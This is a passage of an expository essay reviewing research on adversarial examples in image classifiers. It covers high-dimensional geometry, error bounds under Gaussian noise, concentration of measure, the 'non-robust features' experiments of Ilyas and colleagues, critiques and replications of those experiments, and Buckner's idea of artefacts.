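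With 50 million training points, the network reached such a solution. With one million, most of its 500 weights fell outside the range (the paper gives both 325 and 394 as the number), yet it made no errors on 20 million test points. Gilmer and colleagues estimated its true error rate at far less than one in a billion. A random point's length is spread over all 500 axes, so the errors from weights that are too high and too low nearly cancel. An attacker can shift the point towards the axes with the worst weights. If one weight is 1.1, for example, a point on the inner sphere that lies on that axis gets a score of 1.1, and the network puts it on the wrong sphere.

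The researchers also started a quadratic network with all its weights in the range that made it perfect, then trained it as usual. Its average loss on test data kept falling, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors. Training favored greater confidence on typical points, even when this moved some weights out of that range.

### What errors in noise predict

A similar calculation applies to random noise added to a photograph, even though photographs do not lie on spheres. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, considered Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random number with standard deviation σ to every pixel value.

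Suppose the boundary between the correct label and the wrong ones is flat, as it is for a linear classifier, and lies at distance d from the image. Noise causes an error only if it carries the image across the boundary, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate μ is the probability that this number exceeds d, which is Φ(−d/σ). Solving for d gives

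$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

If σ is 0.1 and the classifier mislabels 1% of the noisy copies, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33 and the nearest error is 0.23 away. The noise has a typical length of σ√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, that length is 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error. For an image with three values, it would be 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error.

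A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, alters each pixel value by about 0.004, or roughly one of the 255 steps in an image file. So if the boundary is flat, a modest error rate under visible noise implies that some change too small to notice also causes an error.

A neural network's boundary is not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula worked for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used a gradient attack to search for the nearest error. Most images fell close to the predicted line. The largest departures came from an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, whose nearest errors were farther away than predicted.

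The formula describes the usual scale of the distances better than it predicts the nearest error for a particular image, which can be much closer. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 received the label "miniature poodle". From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. When the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024, with the label "indri", a kind of lemur.

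### The isoperimetric inequality

A circle encloses a given area with the shortest perimeter, which solves the original isoperimetric problem. The Gaussian version compares sets of points that random noise is equally likely to land in. Widening such a set by a fixed distance in every direction adds the least probability when the set is everything on one side of a flat boundary.

The errors of any classifier form such a set, so if it mislabels a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, and μ is below one half, at least half of those copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the CIFAR-10 example, at least half the noisy copies would be within 0.23 of an error, whatever the network's design. If the errors were scattered in small pockets, as Szegedy and colleagues had imagined, they would be closer to typical noisy images than if they all lay beyond a flat boundary.

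This result holds for any classifier, but it limits the distance to the nearest error from noisy images, whereas adversarial examples usually start from clean ones. For the clean image to which the noise is added, Ford and colleagues had only the flat-boundary formula and its fit to the measurements. They also found that, for five networks, the distances from noisy images were already close to the theoretical limit, so the networks could not become much more robust on those images without making fewer errors in noise.

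A low error rate on new noisy images is difficult to achieve. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with added noise (σ = 0.15) labelled 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

MNIST is an exception to the pattern. An adversarially trained network resisted small perturbations of the digits but labelled only 78.2% correctly under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. It seems to have learned to turn each pixel black or white, which erases small changes. Its output therefore does not change steadily as a perturbation grows, and the flat-boundary formula does not describe it.

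### What a finite test set can miss

A classifier with a perfect test score can still make errors. If its true error rate is p, the probability of no errors on 10,000 independent test images is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This probability is 5% when p is about 0.0003, so at the usual 95% confidence, a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to 0.03%. This limit is tighter than Hoeffding's margin of 1.36 points, which holds for any score. For the spheres network, 20 million correct answers rule out only error rates above roughly one in 7 million.

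On the 500-dimensional inner sphere, if the error rate is 0.03%, the average distance from a point to the nearest error is at most about 0.15. For the bound to allow an average distance of 0.3, the gap between the two spheres, the error rate would have to be roughly one in 100 billion. Confirming that rate by sampling would require testing about 300 billion points without finding an error.

The errors on the sphere are part of the data distribution, so a large enough sample would include one, whereas a camera almost never produces the perturbed photographs.

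Adding random noise to test photographs is also an inefficient way to find adversarial examples. In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) attacked ImageNet images. On each image where the attack succeeded, they then tried 2,000 random changes, which could be up to ten times as large as the attack.

| Network | Images with a successful attack | Of these, images mislabelled after any of 2,000 random changes |
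|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 94.2% | 2.5% |
| VGG19 | 97.1% | 1.4% |

Sutton and colleagues proved that, near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change causes an error falls exponentially as the number of dimensions grows. For an image with 150,528 values, a random change ten times as long as the shortest attack usually moves the image only about 3% of the way to the boundary. If the boundary were flat, even 2,000 attempts would practically never succeed. The few random changes that did cause errors in the experiment mean that the real boundaries bend, or that the attack missed some closer errors.

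### Whether the bounds apply to photographs

Other researchers extended the spheres argument to many more distributions. A space has concentration of measure when every set with a noticeable share of the probability lies close to almost all the points. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (2018) proves that in such a space, no classifier with a fixed error rate, such as 1%, can resist small perturbations. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), by Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, derives limits on robustness for a class that apply even if the classifier makes no errors on unaltered data, provided that it assigns at most half of the space to that class.

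The limits that Shafahi and colleagues derived depend on how densely the data fill the space. If a class is spread thinly over all possible images, almost every member is close to a boundary. If it is packed into a tiny region, the theorem's lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example can fall below zero, which guarantees nothing. They concluded that the distribution of the data matters more than the number of dimensions.

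Photographs seem to occupy a small part of the space of possible images. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proved that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class lies almost entirely in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions. If the classes occupy such regions and are also well separated, a robust classifier does exist. The paper cites people's ability to resist small changes to photographs quite well as a reason to think that natural images are concentrated in this way.

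In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) asked how much of classifiers' failure under attack on real datasets concentration could explain. They searched for a region that contained about as many CIFAR-10 images as a good classifier gets wrong but had few other images nearby. One such region contained 5.94% of the test images, and widening it by 8/255 per pixel value raised this to 18.13%. Concentration therefore doesn't rule out a classifier that gets 5.94% of images wrong normally and only about 18% wrong under attack. The best robust classifier at the time failed on 52.96% of images under attack.

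That classifier also had a higher ordinary error rate, 12.7%. When Mahloujifar and colleagues chose a region of comparable size, widening it brought the total to 29.21%, still far below 52.96%. In *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched among regions with flat boundaries and raised the estimate of the robust accuracy possible on CIFAR-10 to more than 93%. Neither group trained a classifier whose errors fell in these regions, which may be very hard to do. But their results are good evidence that concentration does not force CIFAR-10 classifiers to be as fragile as they are.

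Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the digits and whose average distance from the digits was 6.59. For an ordinary network with a test error of 0.7%, the average distance to an error was only 1.3.

High dimension may still contribute to the problem in another way. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, compared versions of the same images at different resolutions. They estimated that the classes occupied volumes too small for the limits of Shafahi and colleagues to guarantee anything, although this estimate relied heavily on flipped, rotated and cropped copies because there were too few originals. Even so, attacks generally needed a smaller average change per pixel at higher resolutions. They left open whether this comes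 from the data or the design of the networks.

Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, objected that concentration "cannot fully explain the situation observed in practice", because researchers can train reasonably robust classifiers on standard datasets. This is a strong objection to the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable for photographs. It has less force against the formula for noise, which allows a classifier to become more robust by making fewer errors in noise. Ilyas and colleagues objected to the formula because, although errors in noise may account for nearby errors, it does not explain why the classifier errs in noise. They argued that classifiers err because they rely on predictive but fragile patterns in the images.

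### What the geometry implies about competence

If competence means low error on new inputs from the same source, the geometric argument gives no reason to doubt a network's competence. The spheres network is extremely competent in this sense.

If competence means succeeding wherever a capable person does, the noise experiments count against a classifier's competence even without an attacker. Ford and colleagues tested an ordinary ImageNet network that classified 75.9% of clean images correctly, but only 40.3% under Gaussian noise, averaged over five levels of severity. People cope better with such noise, which also makes it hard to argue that high-dimensional geometry alone prevents a classifier from doing as well.

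The consequences are less clear if competence means using the features that define the class. The Potemkin village argument depends on the assumption that a system that has learned a concept won't change its answer when nothing relevant has changed. On the spheres, the relevant feature is distance from the origin, and the quadratic network approximates it with imperfect weights, so whether the network has learned the concept is partly a matter of degree. A nearby error is therefore weak evidence that a classifier uses the wrong features, because measuring the right feature slightly inaccurately can also cause one.

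High accuracy is equally weak evidence that a classifier uses the right features. Gilmer and colleagues calculated that, in 2,000 dimensions, a model could ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an error rate of about one in 100 trillion. Such a model would pass any practical test drawn from the two spheres, but an attacker could move a point from one sphere to the other without changing the model's answer, by altering only the coordinates it ignores.

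## The claim that classifiers rely on predictive features people cannot see

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) tried to measure how much networks depend on patterns other than the shapes and parts people use to recognise things. Two years later, Ilyas and colleagues traced adversarial examples to predictive but fragile patterns.

### Surface statistics

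Jo and Bengio asked how networks that fail on adversarial examples can do so well on new images. They suggested that training and test images share superficial regularities, which a network can learn instead of the concepts behind the labels. Earlier research gave this idea some support by showing that image statistics alone can help predict whether a natural scene contains a given object.

To test the idea, they needed pictures that people would still recognise but whose statistics differed from those of the originals. They used the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Coarse waves (low frequencies) carry the broad layout of the picture, and fine waves (high frequencies) carry its sharp edges and texture. One filter deleted every wave finer than a cut-off. Another deleted a random tenth of the waves, the same ones in every image. Jo and Bengio then trained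 a 200-layer network on each version of CIFAR-10 and tested it on all of them, with these error rates in percent:

| Trained on | Original test images | Fine waves deleted | Random waves deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 5.2 | 23.4 | 11.3 |
| Fine waves deleted | 6.4 | 7.1 | 17.1 |
| Random waves deleted | 6.5 | 34.2 | 5.9 |
| All three versions | 5.4 | 7.3 | 6.3 |

Deleting the fine waves more than quadrupled the ordinary network's error. It did the same on SVHN, a benchmark of photographed house numbers, where the error rose from 1.9% to 8.3%. Extra depth hardly helped. On CIFAR-10, a 92-layer network lost 20.2 percentage points of accuracy, and the 200-layer network lost 18.2.

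Training on all three versions removed most of the gap. Jo and Bengio thought the network had more likely learned a superficial tolerance for these particular filters than the concepts themselves. They also warned that comparing the network with people would be unfair, because people grow up seeing objects in far more varied conditions. To show that the filtered objects stayed recognisable, they presented sample pictures but did not measure human accuracy.

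The experiment shows that networks are sensitive to fine detail, but a network may fail on filtered images only because its training data included none. To establish that it relies on fine detail to classify ordinary images correctly, researchers would have to show that such detail predicts the labels by itself.

### How Ilyas and colleagues define a feature

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* defines a feature f as any rule that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture looks. Ilyas and colleagues scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. In the two-class case, the labels are y = +1 and y = −1.

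A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, so that for some positive number ρ,

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y\cdot f(x)\big]\ge\rho$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after an attacker has done their worst to every image. With Δ(x) for the set of perturbations the attacker may use on x, and γ for another positive number, this means

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta(x)}y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma$$

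where "inf" stands for the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition, but under attack its average agreement with the label falls below zero.

For example, suppose a feature's average agreement with the label is 0.8. If the attacker can lower it by 0.3 on every image, the average falls to 0.5 and the feature is robust. If the attacker can lower it by 1.5, the average falls to −0.7 and the feature indicates the wrong class.

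In this framework, a classifier adds up weighted features and uses the sign of the total to choose a class. Ordinary training rewards a feature only for how well it helps predict the label, so a visible feature such as an animal's ears has no advantage over an equally predictive pattern that nobody can see. Adversarial training penalises features that an attacker can reverse by perturbing the input. Human perception affects the definitions only through Δ, the set of allowed perturbations, because researchers choose perturbations that people hardly notice.

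The case for non-robust features rests mainly on the paper's experiments, because its definitions are loose. In a discussion of the paper published by the online journal Distill in August 2019, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous, because for every robust feature there is a non-robust one that gives the same number on all the data and differs only on perturbed images, which the data source never produces. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) pointed out that a robust feature mixed with a useless fragile one also meets the definition. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), the paper's researchers agreed that the field needed a more precise definition, and said that they had designed theirs to describe and predict their experiments.

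### Training on a "robustified" dataset

In the first experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training set:

1. They trained a network adversarially, so that it relied mainly on robust features.
2. For each training image x, they picked another training image at random, whatever its class, as a starting point.
3. They altered the starting image in 1,000 small steps until the robust network's last internal layer responded to it much as it did to x. The outputs of this layer are the features that the network adds up.
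4. They gave the altered image the label of x.
5. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way, without any attacks, and tested it on the ordinary test set.

Patterns that the robust network ignores should carry over from the randomly chosen starting image, so they should have no relation to the new label. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the robust one. The table gives accuracy in percent and perturbation budgets in the ℓ2 norm.

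| Training | Unaltered test images | Attack, ε = 0.25 | Attack, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, on CIFAR-10 | 95.3 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Adversarial, on CIFAR-10 | 90.8 | 82.5 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary, on the robustified set | 85.4 | 48.2 | 21.9 |
| Ordinary, on the control set | 87.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

Ordinary training on the robustified set produced a network whose accuracy under the weaker attacks levelled off at about 48%, as the researchers tried attacks of up to 2,500 steps. They got the same results when the new network had a different design from the one used to make the images, so the images did not merely encode one network's weights. The result counts against theories that attribute adversarial vulnerability to a component of ordinary training, since the same components produced a fairly robust network once the data had changed.

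The new network was still much less robust than the adversarially trained one. Under the weaker attack, it correctly classified 77.3% of its own training images, 62.5% of new robustified images and 48.3% of ordinary test images. Some of the shortfall therefore comes from overfitting, and some from the difference between robustified and natural images.

Stronger attacks remove nearly all the benefit. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment but allowed every pixel value to change by up to 8/255, which can add up to an ℓ2 distance about seven times the 0.25 budget. An adversarially trained network kept 61.6% of its answers, but a network trained on robustified images kept 2.0%. They found that attacks on this second network mostly exploited non-robust features, which its training set was supposed to lack. They concluded that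 a dataset does not determine which features a network will compute from it, because robust features can contain non-robust ones.

### Training on images that look mislabelled

The second experiment tests whether non-robust features predict labels on their own. It uses images in which only those features match the labels:

1. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they chose a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule that moves each class to the next one in the list. Under the fixed rule, every bird gets the target "cat".
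3. They perturbed the image until the network gave it the target label. The budget was an ℓ2 distance of 0.5, which comes to about two of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value if the change is spread evenly.
4. They labelled the perturbed image with the target class. To a person, the result is a picture of a bird wrongly labelled "cat".
5. They trained a new network on these pairs and tested it on ordinary images with the correct labels.

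They did the same with a simplified ImageNet of nine broad classes, such as "dog" and "insect". Accuracy on the ordinary test sets, in percent, was as follows:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Simplified ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 95.3 | 96.6 |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3 | 87.9 |
| Perturbed images, fixed targets | 43.7 | 64.4 |

The fixed-target result is the more striking of the two, although its accuracy is lower. A network that learned from what people see in those images would call birds "cats" and get almost every ordinary test image wrong. The new network got 43.7% of the CIFAR-10 test images right, compared with 10% for guessing, and its answers matched the shifted labels only 16.2% of the time.

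When the researchers used a robust network to make the perturbations, the result reversed. A network trained on those fixed-target images gave the correct label to 5.8% of ordinary images and the shifted label to 65.5%. The robust network's perturbations apparently contained little that could outweigh the visible content.

The researchers distinguished between a network that is merely sensitive to certain patterns and one that relies on them to classify images. If the original network had merely been sensitive to patterns unrelated to the classes, the perturbations would have consisted of those patterns, and a network that learned them would have done no better than guessing on ordinary photographs. It did much better, so the patterns must also occur in ordinary photographs and help to predict their labels. The result also held on the new CIFAR-10 test set that Recht and colleagues had collected,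 where accuracy was 55% for random targets and 44% for fixed ones.

Other researchers have reproduced the result. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, report that Goh and Nakkiran were both sceptical at first but found the same effect with their own versions of the experiment. Crawford and colleagues obtained 62.0% accuracy with random targets and 33.4% with fixed ones. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, used random targets on five sets of small medical images. Accuracy was well above chance on all five. On PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, it was 59.2%, compared with 11% for guessing.

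### A model with two clouds of points

Ilyas and colleagues also analysed a case simple enough for proofs. Each class is a cloud of points with a Gaussian (bell-curve) spread in every direction. The two clouds have the same shape and are centred at opposite points, μ and −μ. The best classifier weights each direction by the centre's distance from zero in that direction, divided by the cloud's variance in that direction. A direction in which the classes differ only slightly can therefore get a large weight if the points vary even less in that direction.

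Suppose the points have two coordinates. In the first, the centres are at 1 and −1 and the standard deviation is 1. In the second, the centres are at 0.1 and −0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The weights are 1/1 = 1 and 0.1/0.0025 = 40, so the classifier computes x₁ + 40x₂ and gets 98.7% of points right. A classifier using only the first coordinate would get 84.1%.

An attacker who can move each point by a distance of 0.2 can carry it from one centre to the other in the second coordinate. A typical score then falls from 5 to about −3, and the accurate classifier drops to about 9% accuracy. The classifier that uses only the first coordinate still gets 79%. The second coordinate is a useful, non-robust feature. It is as real a difference between the classes as the first, and relying on it is not a mistake when there is no attacker.

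The researchers proved that vulnerability in this model comes from a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. A step of 0.2 uses the same share of the attacker's budget in every direction, but it is large relative to the spread of the data where the cloud is narrow. For a fixed total variance, the vulnerability is smallest when the clouds are round.

They also worked out what adversarial training does for small budgets, using a simplified version of the problem that becomes exact as the number of dimensions grows. The classifier learns the correct centres but acts as if the clouds were wider than they are. A direction with variance s gets the variance

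$$s_r=\frac{s}{2}+\frac{1}{\lambda}+\sqrt{\frac{s}{\lambda}+\frac{s^2}{4}}$$

where 1/λ grows with the attacker's budget. If 1/λ is 0.05, the variance of the narrow coordinate rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625 and its weight falls from 40 to 1.6. The weight of the wide coordinate hardly changes, going from 1 to about 0.9. Adversarial training thus makes the classifier rely less on fragile directions, which in this example costs it some ordinary accuracy.

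Results about Gaussian data sometimes fail on images. *Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) shows that a classifier of two Gaussian classes can reach perfect test accuracy after training on data that an arbitrarily strong attacker has perturbed, even when almost all of the data are in effect mislabelled. This does not happen with CIFAR-10 images. The Gaussian model shows that the explanation is coherent, but only the image experiments provide evidence on whether it is true of photographs.

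### Why the features would explain transfer

If non-robust features are properties of the data, networks trained separately on similar images should learn many of the same ones, and a perturbation that reverses those shared features should fool all the networks.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this by training networks of five designs on the fixed-target images they had made with a ResNet-50. The designs that then reached the highest accuracy on the ordinary test set were also the ones that the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled most often. Five designs is a small sample, and a design that resembles ResNet-50 might score high on both measures for other reasons. The finding also fits the proposal by Goodfellow and colleagues that networks learn similar linear functions, because the two-cloud classifier is linear. The feature account adds that the functions are similar because they pick up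 the same regularities in the data.

### Adversarial examples with nothing to teach

Nakkiran showed that adversarial examples need not contain useful features. The standard attack changes an image to push one network towards classifying it as a chosen target class. Nakkiran added the requirement that ten other networks, trained from different random starting points, still classify the image correctly. This was meant to stop the perturbation from including patterns that all the networks had learned from the data.

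He then repeated the fixed-target experiment on CIFAR-10 with both attacks. The table gives the results as percentages. Transfer is the rate at which a new network gave the attacker's target label, and "shifted labels" are the labels a network would give if it had learned from the visible content of the training images.

| Attack | Transfer | Trained network's accuracy, correct labels | Trained network's accuracy, shifted labels |
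|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ℓ∞ | 52.1 | 23.7 | 40.4 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ∞ | 0.8 | 2.5 | 75.9 |
| Standard, ℓ2 | 82.5 | 33.2 | 27.3 |
| Nakkiran's, ℓ2 | 1.7 | 2.8 | 70.8 |

Nakkiran's attack fooled its target network at least 98% of the time, but the resulting examples rarely fooled other networks, and a network trained on them learned to label birds as cats. He concluded that standard attacks find predictive features, but that "bugs", meaning errors peculiar to one network, are also abundant.

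Nakkiran's second argument used a task with no hidden patterns. Each image is all black or all white, with slight noise in the pixels, and a tenth of the training labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple linear classifier can tolerate changes of up to 0.9 in every pixel. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then reversed its answer on almost every test image. The network had been robust after one pass through the training data, so the weakness came from fitting the wrong labels.

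Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that useful features cause some of the vulnerability, so fixing bugs will not eliminate it. They added that Nakkiran's examples strengthen the link between useful features and transfer, since the perturbations from which networks learned nothing were the ones that did not transfer. This is a fair reply to the claim that adversarial examples are just bugs, but it concedes that a small perturbation that fools a network is not enough to show that the network relies on hidden patterns, as the black and white squares demonstrate.

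They also replied that networks trained on their fixed-target images rely more on the non-robust features than on the visible ones, citing the 43.7% against 16.2%. Nakkiran's replication supports this less clearly. With the standard ℓ∞ attack, the network's predictions matched the visible content more often (40.4% to 23.7%). The network still learned something from the non-robust features, but which kind it relies on more seems to depend on how the researcher makes the perturbations.

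Crawford and colleagues later estimated how common the two kinds of adversarial example are. They attacked one CIFAR-10 network and checked whether the same image also changed the combined output of four others, which differed only in their random starting points. They counted an example as a bug if it changed that output by less than a tenth of the usual difference between ordinary images of the two classes. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 1/255, about 64% of the successful ones were bugs. The share fell to 40% at 3/255 and 0.2% at 8/255.

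The measure depends on the assumption that whatever networks share comes from the data, which is part of the dispute. But another test separated the two kinds of adversarial example in much the same way. When Crawford and colleagues randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured the images, standard adversarial examples kept the target label 95% of the time, while examples made by Nakkiran's method went back to the correct label 86% of the time.

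### Leakage of robust features

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) examined a weakness in the random-target experiment. A perturbation too small to reverse a robust feature can still shift it slightly. Suppose a feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random labels, half the images labelled "cat" are cats and half are dogs, so the feature averages 0 among them. The attack shifts all of these images towards "cat", changing the values to 1.1 and −0.9 and the average to 0.1. The robust feature now weakly predicts the label, and a new network can learn it.

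To estimate the effect of this leakage, Goh trained a linear model on only ten features from a robust linear classifier. With random targets, it reached 23.5% accuracy on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test set. This is a lower bound, because more complex robust features could leak too. Goh compared it with a total of 88%, but that is the ImageNet result, and the CIFAR-10 figure is 63.3%. With fixed targets, his model reached 6.8%, which is below chance.

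Ilyas and colleagues answered that they had designed the fixed-target version because of this problem. If every image labelled "cat" is really a dog, the feature in the example goes from −1 to −0.9 and still indicates a dog. Goh agreed that the fixed-target result was stronger and found it plausible that non-robust features explained most of it. The fixed-target accuracy of 43.7% is therefore better evidence than the random-target accuracy of 63.3%, and the medical results of Mouton and colleagues, which used random targets, may include some leakage.

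### Whether the new network copies the old one

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, argued that the perturbations were unnecessary. He trained a network briefly on CIFAR-10, until it classified 63.1% of test images correctly, and used it to relabel the training images. He kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly and did not alter them. A new network trained only on these images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set.

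Wallace also had a classifier of handwritten digits label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labeled "8". A new network trained only on these pictures and labels scored 91.0% on real digits. He explained both results as distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another from its outputs. On this view, the labels in the experiment by Ilyas and colleagues also carry information about the first network, and the second network partly reconstructs the first from them.

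Ilyas and colleagues accepted the description but thought it was compatible with theirs. Their result held when the two networks had different designs, so the second could not be copying the weights of the first. It could copy the features, but this would help on new photographs only if the features were useful there. They gave the example of a network that associates green backgrounds with frogs and so labels a horse on grass "frog". A second network trained on that mistake learns that green suggests "frog", which is often true. They also pointed to Nakkiran's examples, whose labels match the first network's answers just as well, but a second network trained on them does not learn to classify ordinary images.

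The reply is convincing for the fixed-target experiment, because the visible content there points to the wrong class and the useful information must come from the perturbations. Wallace's network learned to label photographs correctly from a dataset whose labels were all wrong, but his images were ordinary photographs with many visible clues, such as the green grass. His results do not show that non-robust features were involved, so learning correct labels from wrong ones does not by itself show what kind of feature a network has learned.

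### High-frequency patterns and distribution shift

Justin Gilmer and Dan Hendrycks thought the conclusion was right but too narrow. According to a summary by Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, the two argued that non-robust features are a special case of the superficial correlations long studied in research on distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model is trained on and the data it is used on. Gilmer and Hendrycks pointed to networks trained and tested on ImageNet pictures from which an extreme filter had removed everything but the finest detail. The pictures looked plain grey to people, but the networks still labelled half of them correctly. This result provides evidence that Jo and Bengio's experiment did not, that fine detail predicts the labels by itself, and it involves no adversarial perturbations.

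Gilmer and Hendrycks also objected to calling adversarially trained networks robust, because the training made networks less sensitive to changes in fine and medium detail but more sensitive to some coarse changes. On images with simulated fog, it lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3%. They concluded that these networks also rely on superficial patterns, but different ones from those ordinary networks use. Ilyas and colleagues agreed that small perturbations are only a tiny part of what networks should withstand, and saw the results on fine detail as further support for their thesis. But if a feature can survive small perturbations and fail in fog, being robust in their sense does not mean that people use it.

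*Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ordinary images in the ImageNet validation set. Both networks were right on 66.1% of the images and both were wrong on 19.6%. The standard network alone was right on 10.0%, and the adversarially trained one alone on 4.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the standard network's errors on that 4.3% to non-robust patterns in the images.

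They support this by removing fine waves from the images. The standard network's accuracy fell from 100% to 23.7% on the images that it alone had got right. With a milder filter, the standard network's accuracy rose from 0% to 31.8% on the images that only the robust network had got right. Some of this would happen with any change to the pictures, because accuracy can't rise above 100% or fall below 0%. Cropping 2% from the edges also moved about a third of the images out of the 4.3% group, though nearly as many others replaced them. The images in this group may often be borderline cases for the standard network, rather than pictures with a lasting flaw.

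### What the test score had measured

The fixed-target experiment and its replications are strong evidence that ordinary photographs contain patterns which predict their labels and which small perturbations can reverse. It is a separate question whether these patterns belong to the scenes, are artefacts of the kind Buckner proposes, or come from interference between concepts that share space in a network. In any of these cases, the network reached 95.3% accuracy by using signals that correlate with the labels in new images from the same source.

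Nothing in ordinary training requires a network to use the same evidence as people, so it was a mistake to assume that a network as accurate as a person did so. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon". A perturbed image of a panda still clearly looks like a panda to us, but much of the evidence the network used now points to "gibbon". They add that no explanation of such a network's answer can both make sense to people and accurately describe what the network does.

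The experiments partly support the Potemkin village argument that a classifier's accuracy comes from something that merely accompanies the concept. They show that non-robust features alone are enough for a fair score, but not how much of the ordinary network's 95.3% depends on them. The adversarially trained network got 90.8% of the same unaltered images right while relying far less on non-robust features, so robust features can support most of the score. An ordinary network may use both kinds on all images, with the non-robust ones changing its answer only on the harder images.

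The features a network uses matter even when nobody attacks it. On PathMNIST, Mouton and colleagues found that an ordinary network had a test accuracy of 88.6% and an adversarially trained one 76.1%. When they altered the images, for example by blurring them or adding noise, the ordinary network fell to 24.9% and the adversarially trained one to 45.8%. The adversarially trained networks also did better on altered images in three of the other four datasets, but not in the one of chest X-rays. The images were small and the damage was artificial, and training on damaged images might have narrowed the gap. Even so, a hospital choosing between the two PathMNIST networks by test accuracy would pick the one that does worse on poor images.

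## Whether non-robust features are real patterns, artefacts or interference

Ilyas and colleagues concluded from their experiments with mislabelled images that non-robust features belong to the data. But a predictive pattern could also arise from the way a network processes images or stores what it has learned. Where the pattern comes from matters for judging competence. A radiologist who sees a real sign of disease that colleagues miss is better at the job than they are. Relying on a smear on the scanner would not make a radiologist better, even if the smear predicted disease because the sickest patients happened to be scanned on the dirtiest machine.

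### Artefacts

Buckner observed that critics of non-robust features tended to dismiss them as random noise, while defenders took them to be real patterns. He proposed a third possibility, that some are artefacts, which are systematic, reproducible patterns produced by the interaction between an instrument and the world. Lens flare, for example, matches no object in the scene, but it isn't random, and a viewer can use it to infer where the sun was.

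Artefacts mislead people who do not know their origin. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, and a listener might conclude that the horn itself has changed. People who understand this Doppler effect can use it, as weather forecasters do to measure the speed of an approaching storm.

Buckner's other main example, the Gibbs phenomenon, is closer to machine learning. A Fourier series approximates a signal by adding up smooth waves. For a signal that jumps between −1 and 1, the sum of the first N waves is

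$$f_N(t)=\frac{4}{\pi}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sin\big((2j-1)t\big)}{2j-1}$$

The sum overshoots to about 1.18 just after the jump with five waves, and to about the same height but closer to the jump with 125. No finite number of waves removes the overshoot. The overshoot reliably shows where the signal jumps but gives the wrong height. A doctor could use it to time heartbeats, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

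Buckner does not claim that non-robust features are artefacts. He cautions that the fact that people cannot see a pattern is no evidence that it is an artefact. Many animals, for example, have four kinds of colour-detecting cell, where most people have three, and can see real contrasts in a bird's plumage that we cannot.

### Grue and natural kinds

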